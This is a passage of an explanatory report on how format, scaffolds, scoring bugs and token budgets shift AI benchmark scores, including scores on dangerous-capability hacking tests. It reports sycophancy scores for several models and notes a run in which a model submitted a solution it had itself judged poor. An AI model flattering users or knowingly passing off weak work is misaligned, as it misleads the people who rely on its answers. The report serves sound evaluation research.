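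*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) reports an extreme case of rejected answers. Four models from 2024 or earlier answered the same questions in five layouts. When the prompt asked for JSON, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 0.7%. It began 85% of its replies with a code fence (a line of backticks that marks a block of code), although the prompt had ruled out such markup. The scoring program could extract an answer from only 2.8% of the replies. Qwen-2.5-72B's score varied by only 2.4 points between layouts. Mehta cut off every reply at 24 tokens, which may have caused some of the failures.

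Whether a badly formatted answer should count as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. A company whose software needs valid JSON can't use Phi-4's replies, but someone looking for dangerous information could read them easily. A dangerous capability evaluation should therefore give the model credit for them.

But rigid scoring probably doesn't explain everything. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. Across 30 characters, MMLU scores varied by 16 to 29 points in four open-weight models and by 46 points in GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure depends on an outlier, a score of 33% with a question mark, against an average of 69%. The team did not rescore the replies with a judge, so rigid scoring may explain part of these gaps too.

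Researchers looked inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B, while it searched for an entry in a list. With line breaks between the examples instead of spaces, the network gave 25% more weight to the correct entry, so the separator changed how the model processed the prompt. One remedy was to state in the prompt which separator it used, which raised Llama-3.1-70B's average score on a set of commonsense questions from 52% to 78%.

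### Multiple choice, open answers and scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared the effects of format and scaffolds on newer models. Its four benchmarks measure safety behaviour, not dangerous capability. They cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) and whether a model refuses the right requests.

Gringras collected 62,808 runs and analysed 60,112. The six models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Each answered the questions in four configurations:

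- a direct question with no scaffold
- ReAct, a loop in which the model reasons and can use a few simple tools
- a multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer
- map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, sends them to separate "worker" calls and combines the results

With direct questions, 75.9% of answers were safe. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin Gringras had set in advance for a negligible effect. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points.

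Much of the map-reduce loss seems to come from a change of format, because the splitting step usually dropped the answer options and gave the workers an open question. When Gringras restored the options on a sample of bias and truthfulness questions, four of the five models tested recovered 40% to 91% of their lost points, while Llama 4 recovered none. The averages also hide opposite effects. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

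A separate experiment compared the formats directly. Five of the models answered 220 questions both with and without options, for 4,400 records in all.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | -1.0 |
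| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | -9.2 |

On the three safety benchmarks, format changed the score by about 5 to 20 points. These figures also include the effect of the scoring method, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones.

The MMLU result is the closest to a dangerous capability evaluation, since it concerns what a model knows. All five models did better when they could see the options, perhaps because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. However, the gap was inflated because three of the 50 open questions still referred to options that had been removed. Without those questions, the gap for direct answers fell from 8.8 to 6.0 points. A multiple-choice quiz on pathogens might likewise overstate what a model could explain unaided, but Gringras did not test this.

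The loss of the answer options may carry over more readily to tests of dangerous capabilities, because any scaffold that divides up a task can drop something the model needs. If an agent assigned to break into a server never receives the server's address, its failure is not evidence about the model's hacking skill.

### Technical faults

Technical faults are mistakes, not choices between reasonable alternatives as formatting is. Gringras describes several in the study's own software. One scoring script treated any single capital letter as the model's answer, including the "I" in "I can determine that". This produced a 48-point gap between two agent frameworks, one of which tended to produce long replies. Fixing the script reduced the gap to 15 points.

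Another script left out the answer options, so no model chose "unknown" on the bias questions, and the frameworks seemed to make the models more biased. A configuration error set the length limit for scaffolded replies to half the planned value. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered 2,000 questions meant for Gemini 3 Pro, and Gringras had to discard those answers.

Even a sensible scoring rule can reject valid answers. Llama 4's replies often discuss the options before giving an answer. When Gringras scored the last answer in each reply instead of the first, the model's accuracy on the bias benchmark rose from 76.7% to 93.0%.

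Agents have more parts that can break. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, list several examples without measuring how common they are. A provider's content filter may block a request before it reaches the model, and the benchmark may then record a failed task. One program may accept a tool command that another rejects as badly formed. A scaffold may delete old messages to save space, including one the agent needs later. The missing files and failed internet connections that Seah and colleagues found in their hacking runs are similar faults.

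Most faults lower scores, because a long task succeeds only if every necessary step works. Suppose an agent needs 20 commands to solve a challenge, and each has a 2% chance of hitting a fault that ends the run. About 67% of runs (0.98²⁰) will avoid a fault, so a model that would otherwise solve 60% of the challenges scores about 40%. Faults that raise scores are rarer, because a broken tool is very unlikely to print the hidden flag by accident.

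Technical faults happen, for instance when a task leaks its own solution or a scorer gives credit for a wrong answer. In Gringras's format experiment, the scoring program failed to extract an answer from ten multiple-choice replies and scored at least five of them as safe. In tests of safety behaviour, a fault can easily make a model look safer, because an agent with broken tools can't do much harm with them.

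Testers understand repairs much better than wording. They can find a rejected answer in the log, see why the program rejected it, and predict that accepting it will raise the score. They can't make such predictions about punctuation. Sclar and colleagues took a format, changed one feature, then changed another, and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, as chance would produce.

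Fixing a fault also helps every model that runs into it, whereas a format that happens to work well may help only one. Testers still have to look equally hard for faults in every model's runs, because if they read only one model's logs, they will raise only that model's score.

### Testing with several prompts

Sclar and colleagues recommend testing several plausible formats and reporting the range of scores, because nobody can tell in advance which format will work best. The same goes for wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the prompt changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

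Testing many prompts can be cheap when the questions are short. Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats for less than $10 per task with GPT-3.5, by concentrating on the formats that looked best or worst so far. Hua and colleagues found that 12 prompts gave much the same results as more than 100. Agent runs cost far more, so evaluators may be able to afford only a few prompts.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses five versions of each prompt, including one with three worked examples and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. Both additions can help a model solve the problem, so the spread in scores across these versions can reflect that help as well as sensitivity to meaningless changes.

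Mehta also recommends publishing the share of replies that the scorer could extract an answer from. Gringras calculates scores twice, once counting unreadable replies as failures and once excluding them. For Gemini 3 Pro on the multiple-choice benchmarks, ReAct lowered the safety score by 1.6 points in the first calculation and raised it by 0.6 points in the second.

For a dangerous capability, the set of tasks that the model solved with at least one prompt matters more than the average score across prompts, because every genuine success counts towards the lower bound on the model's ability. If a model solves 30% of the tasks with one prompt and 45% with at least one of five prompts, the tester should also run the original prompt five times, because the extra tries alone might account for the gain.

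## How much do scaffolds change a score?

Changing a model's scaffold, which many researchers call a "harness", can leave its score where it was or move it by more than 30 points. The largest changes come from scaffolds that leave out something the model needs, such as a suitable tool or the record of its own reasoning. Adding planners and critics to a scaffold that already works usually has a much smaller effect.

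### How three scaffolds work

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three common scaffold designs. To see how they differ, suppose an agent has to find which museum in a spreadsheet opened first, but the spreadsheet lists only the museums' names.

ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", is the same loop that the agent follows in the InterCode hacking test. The model writes a thought, requests an action and reads the result before choosing the next action. Here it might open the spreadsheet, search the web for the first museum, and continue until it submits an answer. The model can adjust to what it finds, but it never has to plan the whole job, and nothing checks its answer.

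A planner-actor-rater scaffold calls the same model in three roles. The planner reads the question and writes a short list of next steps, without using tools or proposing an answer. The actor follows the list, looks up the museums and submits an answer. The rater either accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason, such as a missing museum. The planner then revises the list and the cycle starts again. The rater can catch slips, but it is the same model as the actor and doesn't have the correct answer, so it may approve a mistake it would have made itself.

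In plan-then-execute, the model first writes a detailed plan, again without tools. The scaffold then starts a fresh conversation and gives the model the plan to carry out with tools. Because the model plans before it opens the spreadsheet, the plan may not account for the missing opening dates, and there is no second planning phase after the model opens the file.

### The GAIA comparison

Starace, an independent researcher, ran these scaffolds on GAIA, a set of 466 questions that test general assistants on web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace used 139 questions with public answers, 53 from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2. Five models each attempted every question three times with each scaffold. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. Starace pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and analysis plan before collecting any data.

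A software error cut some runs short. The Level 2 scores below count those runs as failures. The last two columns show the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold, first with those runs counted as failures and then with them left out.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Plan-then-execute | Gap, cut-off runs as failures | Gap, cut-off runs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% | 20.2 | 26.2 |
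| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 9.7 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% | 14.0 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Starace had predicted that at least one model would show a gap of ten points or more on Level 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 did, scoring 45.9% under ReAct and 22.6% under plan-then-execute.

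The prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold did not hold overall. On Level 1, once Starace left out the cut-off runs, the gap shrank as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku, the smallest Claude model, to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the largest. But on Level 2, Opus had the widest gap. A statistical test confirmed that scaffolds affected some models more than others, but not in the predicted order.

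Two narrower predictions did little better. Starace expected the planner-actor-rater scaffold to beat ReAct on Level 2. It did for the Claude models, but its advantage for Gemini and GPT-5.5 was too small to distinguish from chance. Plan-then-execute did not consistently help on questions with attached documents, though only 16 questions had one.

The software error makes the headline figure of 28 points uncertain. Midway through the experiment, Anthropic's service began to return an error code that its own software library could not read, and 314 runs ended early. All of them used Claude models in the two scaffolds with planners, probably because only those scaffolds used Anthropic's web search. Counting these runs as failures understates the two scaffolds' scores, since some of the runs would have succeeded. Leaving them out probably overstates the scores, because the error occurred after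 the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from the conversation. It therefore affected long runs, which are often the hard ones, while ReAct's hard runs stayed in the count. The true gap for Opus on Level 2 probably lies between 14 and 28 points.

The scaffolds also differed in their tools: ReAct had a web browser, while planner-actor-rater and plan-then-execute both had a search tool and a text editor. A gap between ReAct and either of the others may therefore be due to the tools rather than the planning, so the fairest comparison is between the two scaffolds with identical tools. Opus's Level 2 scores on those two differ by 1 point without the cut-off runs. Sonnet's differ by 4 points and Haiku's by 26. The Claude results in this comparison fit the prediction that Starace rejected. The Gemini results fit it less well, since a top Gemini model scored 11 points higher with plan-then-execute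 than with planner-actor-rater.

The registered plan had the models' built-in reasoning on, but Starace also left that off because its cost varied unpredictably between providers. Without it, writing a plan may be the model's only way to reason before it acts. Ku's law school test suggested that reasoning models gain nothing from instructions on how to reason, so the planning scaffolds might have helped less with reasoning on.

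Finally, the gap between the best and worst of three scores can't be negative, so chance alone produces a gap even when the scaffolds are equally good. For GPT-5.5, no two scaffolds differed significantly on either level.

### Do the developers' own scaffolds do better?

Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned the scaffolds of the coding agents they sell, Claude Code and Codex, for their own models. If tuning matters much, a tester with a home-made scaffold will underestimate those models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, checked this in February 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, counted in the hours they take a skilled human.

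METR normally uses either ReAct or its own scaffold, Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, an advisor sets out a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, and several more compare the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated proposal. Starace's planner-actor-rater scaffold began as an approximation of Triframe, but its rater judges finished answers instead of single actions.

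Codex is a simple loop with a more sophisticated file editor. Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start helper agents to search code or plan. Both give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including advice to keep a to-do list.

METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with its earlier runs of the model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with its earlier runs in Triframe. It used a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the recorded results and recalculates the time horizon for each one. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe did better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

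The transcripts suggest that the commercial scaffolds did no better because their designers expected a person to be watching. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the last step of its four-step plan and submitted it anyway.

METR also looked for problems that could have lowered the commercial scaffolds' scores. Its scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. It also gave Opus in Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the preliminary result barely changed. A version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might still do better in Codex, and METR thinks that small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, could help moderately. The test is therefore stronger evidence against a large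 advantage for Claude Code and Codex than against a small one.

Several things could explain why scaffolds mattered a lot on GAIA but little in METR's tests. METR had no weak baseline, since all four of its scaffolds were working, already debugged tools. All four also let the model run commands, which covers most of what a software task needs. Many GAIA questions, by contrast, depend on web access, and Starace's scaffolds differed in the web access they provided. METR's models had also learned in training to plan and carry out long tasks, so a scaffold with a planner offered them little new. Starace's models had learned this too, but they ran with reasoning turned off.

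### Training and scaffolding in 2024

An older METR experiment supports the explanation based on training. In March 2024, METR studied how much more dangerous a model could become through further work after an evaluation. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, such as building a small web server, fixing a broken one and answering research questions. A basic scaffold gave each version a command line and Python.

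The raw version of GPT-4, trained only to continue text, succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, succeeded on 30% with the same scaffold. METR then improved the scaffold in steps, switching to OpenAI's own format for calling tools and adding tools for file editing, browsing and structured reasoning. In the scaffold's last version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. Success rose to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

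Two ready-made scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. So in 2024 a tester could more easily lower a model's score by picking a popular scaffold than raise it by building an elaborate one.

The contrast between training and scaffolding may be somewhat overstated. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and more effort might have raised the 5%. It also chose tasks on which it expected its agents to differ, which can exaggerate every difference. But OpenAI trained GPT-4 for ordinary helpfulness, not for dangerous tasks, so scaffolds might add more on those tasks.

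Researchers sometimes express such gains as the extra training compute that would raise the score by the same amount. AISI's figure for elicitation in general is five to twenty times. METR offers a rougher comparison, in which switching its best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 raised success about as much as OpenAI's training of GPT-4 did. If the 8-point gain from scaffolding is real, it was about a third as large as the gain from that switch.

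Such conversions depend heavily on which gain is used. Suppose that ten times the training compute raises a score by 20 points. A scaffold that adds 8 points is then equivalent to 10^(8/20), or about 2.5, times the compute, and one that adds 28 points is equivalent to about 25 times. If the 28 points are a good scaffold's advantage over a bad one, the larger multiplier mainly reflects the bad scaffold's poor performance.

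### Weak baselines

This problem probably affects a widely cited gap between two scores for the same model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that the model has to fix in the original code. The deliberately simple scaffold gave the model a command line, Python and a file editor, stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens, and made one attempt. The best entry on the public leaderboard with the same model solved 62.2%.

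These 29 points combine the effects of several changes. The best public scaffolds often had separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again, and many used more computation on each problem. The leader was also the best of many entries, so it had the same advantage from luck as the winning phrase in a prompt contest. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, so the model may also have differed slightly.

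The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports a result between these two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49.0% with SWE-agent, a scaffold that researchers built for this kind of work. If the versions match, moving from a bare scaffold to a decent one accounts for more than half of the 29-point gap, and moving from a decent one to the best accounts for the rest.

The same survey suggests that the choice of scaffold now matters less on this benchmark. GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6% with three scaffolds, even though that range covers two models.

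A scaffold that doesn't suit the task can still cut a recent model's score by half or more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a public leaderboard's results on 50 SWE-bench problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with a general-purpose scaffold meant for every benchmark on the site. GPT-5 solved 46% with SWE-agent and 12% with the general-purpose scaffold. Each combination had a single run, but a difference of 17 problems out of 50 is too large to be luck.

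The differences are small again among scaffolds built for coding. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three such scaffolds on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation between solved and failed runs, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%.

That last figure is a share of variance, so even a small value can mean a difference of a few points. If about half of all runs succeed, the variance of a single result is 0.25. The scaffold's share is then 0.003 × 0.25, and its square root gives a typical difference between scaffolds of about 2.7 points. The same calculation gives about 8 points between models. One model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two.

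The scaffolds differed more in token use. Another of the models, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. Under a fixed token budget, that difference could change the model's score.

### A scaffold that discards the model's reasoning

The largest recent gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. A model scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with human players. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026. The flagship version, Astra, achieved it with a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models. Astra scored 70.3% with the standard scaffold, according to an ARC Prize figure that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

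OpenAI had found the cause of such gaps in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages.

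OpenAI changed two settings: it kept the reasoning, and it summarised long conversations instead of cutting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize later measured a similar effect itself. In September it tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapted one. Even with no extra reasoning effort, the adapted scaffold beat the best standard result by 34 points. It also cost less at every level of effort.

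This model did not need help with planning, but its developer had trained it to build on its earlier reasoning, which the standard scaffold removed. Training a model to act as an agent can therefore make elaborate scaffolds unnecessary while making the model more dependent on a few features it learned to use.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize, in its reply to OpenAI, defended a standard scaffold without provider-specific settings as the fair way to compare models. ARC Prize also believes that a future general intelligence should manage under those conditions. It now publishes results from both scaffolds under separate labels. Zhu and colleagues make the same distinction more generally. A shared scaffold supports a claim about which model does better within it, while separately tuned scaffolds support a claim about complete agents,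 and a single ranking shouldn't mix the two.

The adapted scaffold is more relevant to a dangerous capability evaluation, because the two settings are part of OpenAI's public service and a criminal using that service has no reason to switch them off.

### Which models are most sensitive?

The evidence conflicts on whether stronger models are more or less sensitive to the scaffold than weaker ones. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks in several languages, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while the score of GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from China, varied by less than a point across scaffolds. But *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites earlier work on another benchmark in which weaker models were more sensitive.

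A model's familiarity with a scaffold may explain more of the difference in scores than the scaffold's strength does. *Finding the Right Fit* also describes an experiment that trained one model further inside different scaffolds. The training added 0.6 points in Qwen Code, which the model's developer had made, and 22.6 points in Codex. The model presumably knew Qwen Code's conventions already and had to learn those of Codex.

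This would also reconcile the Claude results. *PolyWorkBench* found that Opus 4.8 scored far higher with Claude Code than with Codex, while METR found that Opus 4.5 did no better with Claude Code than with ReAct. Codex is a scaffold that OpenAI tuned for its own models, and ReAct is a neutral loop with few special requirements. An unfamiliar scaffold may lower a model's score even if the model does little better with its own scaffold than with a plain one. This is a guess, because the two experiments used different models and tasks.

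*Harness-Bench* (2026) compared scaffolds on realistic work tasks with ten models and found that no scaffold was best for all of them. Similarly, in METR's preliminary runs, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. A tester who uses only one scaffold will probably underestimate some models.

### Do models at least keep their order?

If the scaffold shifted every model's score by a similar amount, testers could still trust the ranking. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems reassuring on this point. Across eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, it found that rankings stayed stable while absolute scores became hard to predict.

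Ndzomga, however, asked whether testers could save money by running only some of the tasks. In the most relevant check, Ndzomga set aside all the agents that used one scaffold, then used the other agents' results to choose tasks, learn how scores on those tasks relate to full scores, and predict the full results of the agents set aside. With the best way of choosing tasks, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.92, and about 90% of pairs of agents came out in the right order. The predicted scores were much less accurate, explaining 65% of the variation between agents, compared with 90% when agents with the same scaffold could also inform the prediction.

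An "agent" in this study is a model together with its scaffold, and each agent keeps its scaffold throughout. The stable rankings therefore show that a shorter test can put the same agents in the same order as the full test, but not that models keep their order when the scaffold changes. Seven of the eight benchmarks had only two scaffolds each, so they could provide little evidence about that in any case.

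Direct tests disagree on whether changing the scaffold changes how models rank. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on AI research tasks using Claude Code, each model's own scaffold and an open-source scaffold. The models ranked in the same order with every scaffold. When the best of three runs counted, no model's score changed by more than 0.035 between scaffolds. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 combinations of model and scaffold in which rankings reversed.

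Some reversals may be noise, because two models can easily swap places between identical runs when a test has so few tasks. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate on 15 customer-service tasks by 27 points, or four tasks. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73% on one run and 87% on a second run with nothing changed.

Even a perfectly stable ranking would be of limited use for assessing dangerous capabilities, because two models can be in the right order while both score 30 points too low. A safety threshold requires a claim about absolute capability, and Ndzomga advises against using the shortened test for such claims.

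## How much does the token budget change a score?

A larger token budget can raise a model's score by ten points or more on hard tasks, but it adds almost nothing on others. In AISI's hacking tests, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones did, so scores under a limit that was once ample may now understate what a model can do.

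### How a cap ends a run

If a limit on tokens, turns, time or money ends a run one command before the agent would have found the flag, the agent scores zero, the same as an agent that made no progress.

Agents use up tokens quickly because the model usually processes the conversation again before each command, and testers count both input and output. With a history of 50,000 tokens, 50 more commands use 2.5 million tokens, equal to the baseline budget for a run in the government institutes' joint exercise.

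Caps on tokens and turns differ widely between tests. *Capture the Flags* (2026), a study of hacking challenges, allows 200,000 tokens per run. *ExploitBench* (2026), which uses flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, allows 300 turns and credits a model with everything it achieved in any of three runs. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 published sources of benchmark scores and found that 42 did not state a token limit and 57 did not state a turn limit.

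Until recently, the cap on tokens rarely affected scores. In METR's tests for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), most models' scores stopped improving well before the models reached their token limits. Models of that period tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added expense.

Testers can spend a larger budget on one long attempt (serial spending) or on several short ones (parallel spending). In a long attempt, the agent can explore, notice a mistake and correct it. The conversation eventually becomes longer than the model can process at once, so the scaffold replaces older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. With short attempts, the agent starts fresh each time, which helps if it chose a bad approach early on, but each attempt has fewer tokens and can't build on the others.

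### The March 2026 experiment

AISI ran the hacking tests with Irregular, a company that evaluates models' cyber capabilities. Each used part of its own private set of tasks, and both tested models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, with compaction, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rates rose with the budget for both older and newer models, but older models gained less at higher budgets. The newer models could make use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators typically allowed.

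The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is between four and five doublings, each adding about 5.4 points. The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens per attempt, and the last, from 25 to 50 million, takes 25 million.

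The samples were large enough to show the rise but too small to estimate the success rate precisely at any one budget. AISI also couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, but comparing models with the same type of scaffold suggests that the newer models themselves were better at using long runs.

At the 50-million-token limit, a single run cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

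### What a success costs

A low success rate is also less reassuring when runs are cheap, because an attacker can afford many attempts. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. On two of its challenges, many criminals could afford that cost. A model exploited a misused encryption scheme in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or about $224 per success. On the other challenge, which required moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.2% of runs at about $40 per run, or $965 per success.

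This measure suits an attacker who can try many targets and loses little by failing. It is less useful for a spy with one well-guarded target, because a single failed attempt may alert the defenders. If a model never succeeds, cost per success can't be calculated, so Irregular recommends reporting how much the tester spent before giving up. A task still unsolved after $10,000 is much better evidence of a limit than one abandoned after $2.

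AISI and Irregular also plotted cost per success against the budget. The cost is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that will fail anyway. AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget without overspending. That budget is the most economical for an attacker, but the model can sometimes do much more with a larger one. Suppose runs costing $4 succeed 20% of the time and runs costing $10 succeed 30% of the time. The larger budget raises the cost per success from $20 to $33, but it also reveals more of the model's ability.

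### Beyond hacking

In mid-2026 AISI followed up with tests in other fields. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. All six models used the same ReAct scaffold with compaction. The table shows the average gain when the budget rose from the top of the usual published range to the study's cap. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

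| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
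| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench is small only because its token budget rose by barely a third, and all six models were still improving at the cap. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger raised scores by almost nothing. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, so the gain amounts to about one and a half problems.

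AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises the follow-up, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This is consistent with the table, which starts from budgets that were already large. Extra budget barely helps with coding only when the starting budget is large. That may also be why four times as many tokens barely changed the result in METR's check of Claude Code.

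The scoring was generous too. An agent could submit up to 999 answers and needed only one to be correct. In half of the runs, the software reported whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A hacker gets this feedback immediately, because an exploit either works or doesn't, but someone who asks a model for laboratory advice may have to run an experiment to find out whether the advice is right.

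### One long attempt or ten short ones?

McFadyen and colleagues also used their recorded runs to compare one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting the ten as a success if any one succeeded. At the full budget, splitting raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. It raised the score on TerminalBench by 6 points, and on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro by 3. At smaller total budgets, splitting lowered the scores on the last three benchmarks because no single attempt had enough tokens to finish. Newer models gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath three of them did better with one long run.

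*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, is the second technical paper behind AISI's follow-up and explains why serial and parallel spending differ. For any one task, the number of tokens an agent needs varies little between successful runs on a logarithmic scale. If a task typically takes 8 to 12 million tokens, ten attempts of 1 million will almost always fail. As the budget for a single attempt grows, the success rate for that task stays near zero and then climbs steeply around 10 million. The score for a whole benchmark rises smoothly because it averages many of these curves, each climbing at a different point.

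Long attempts eventually lose their advantage over repeated independent ones, though. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess. For comparison, if the number of independent attempts is multiplied by ten, the best of the larger set beats the best of the original set with odds of ten to one, a gain of 400 Elo points. The agents kept improving as their budgets grew, but their rate of improvement peaked early and then declined. Past a certain point, a tester gets better results by starting a new session than by extending the old one.

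### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Testers estimate it by fitting a curve of success rate against task length. METR usually uses a level of 50%, and AISI often uses 80%. AISI has timed experts on over a third of its hacking tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

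In the follow-up, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. The 14-hour estimate is much less certain because it is an extrapolation. The longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI had earlier written that, without the cap, the strongest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

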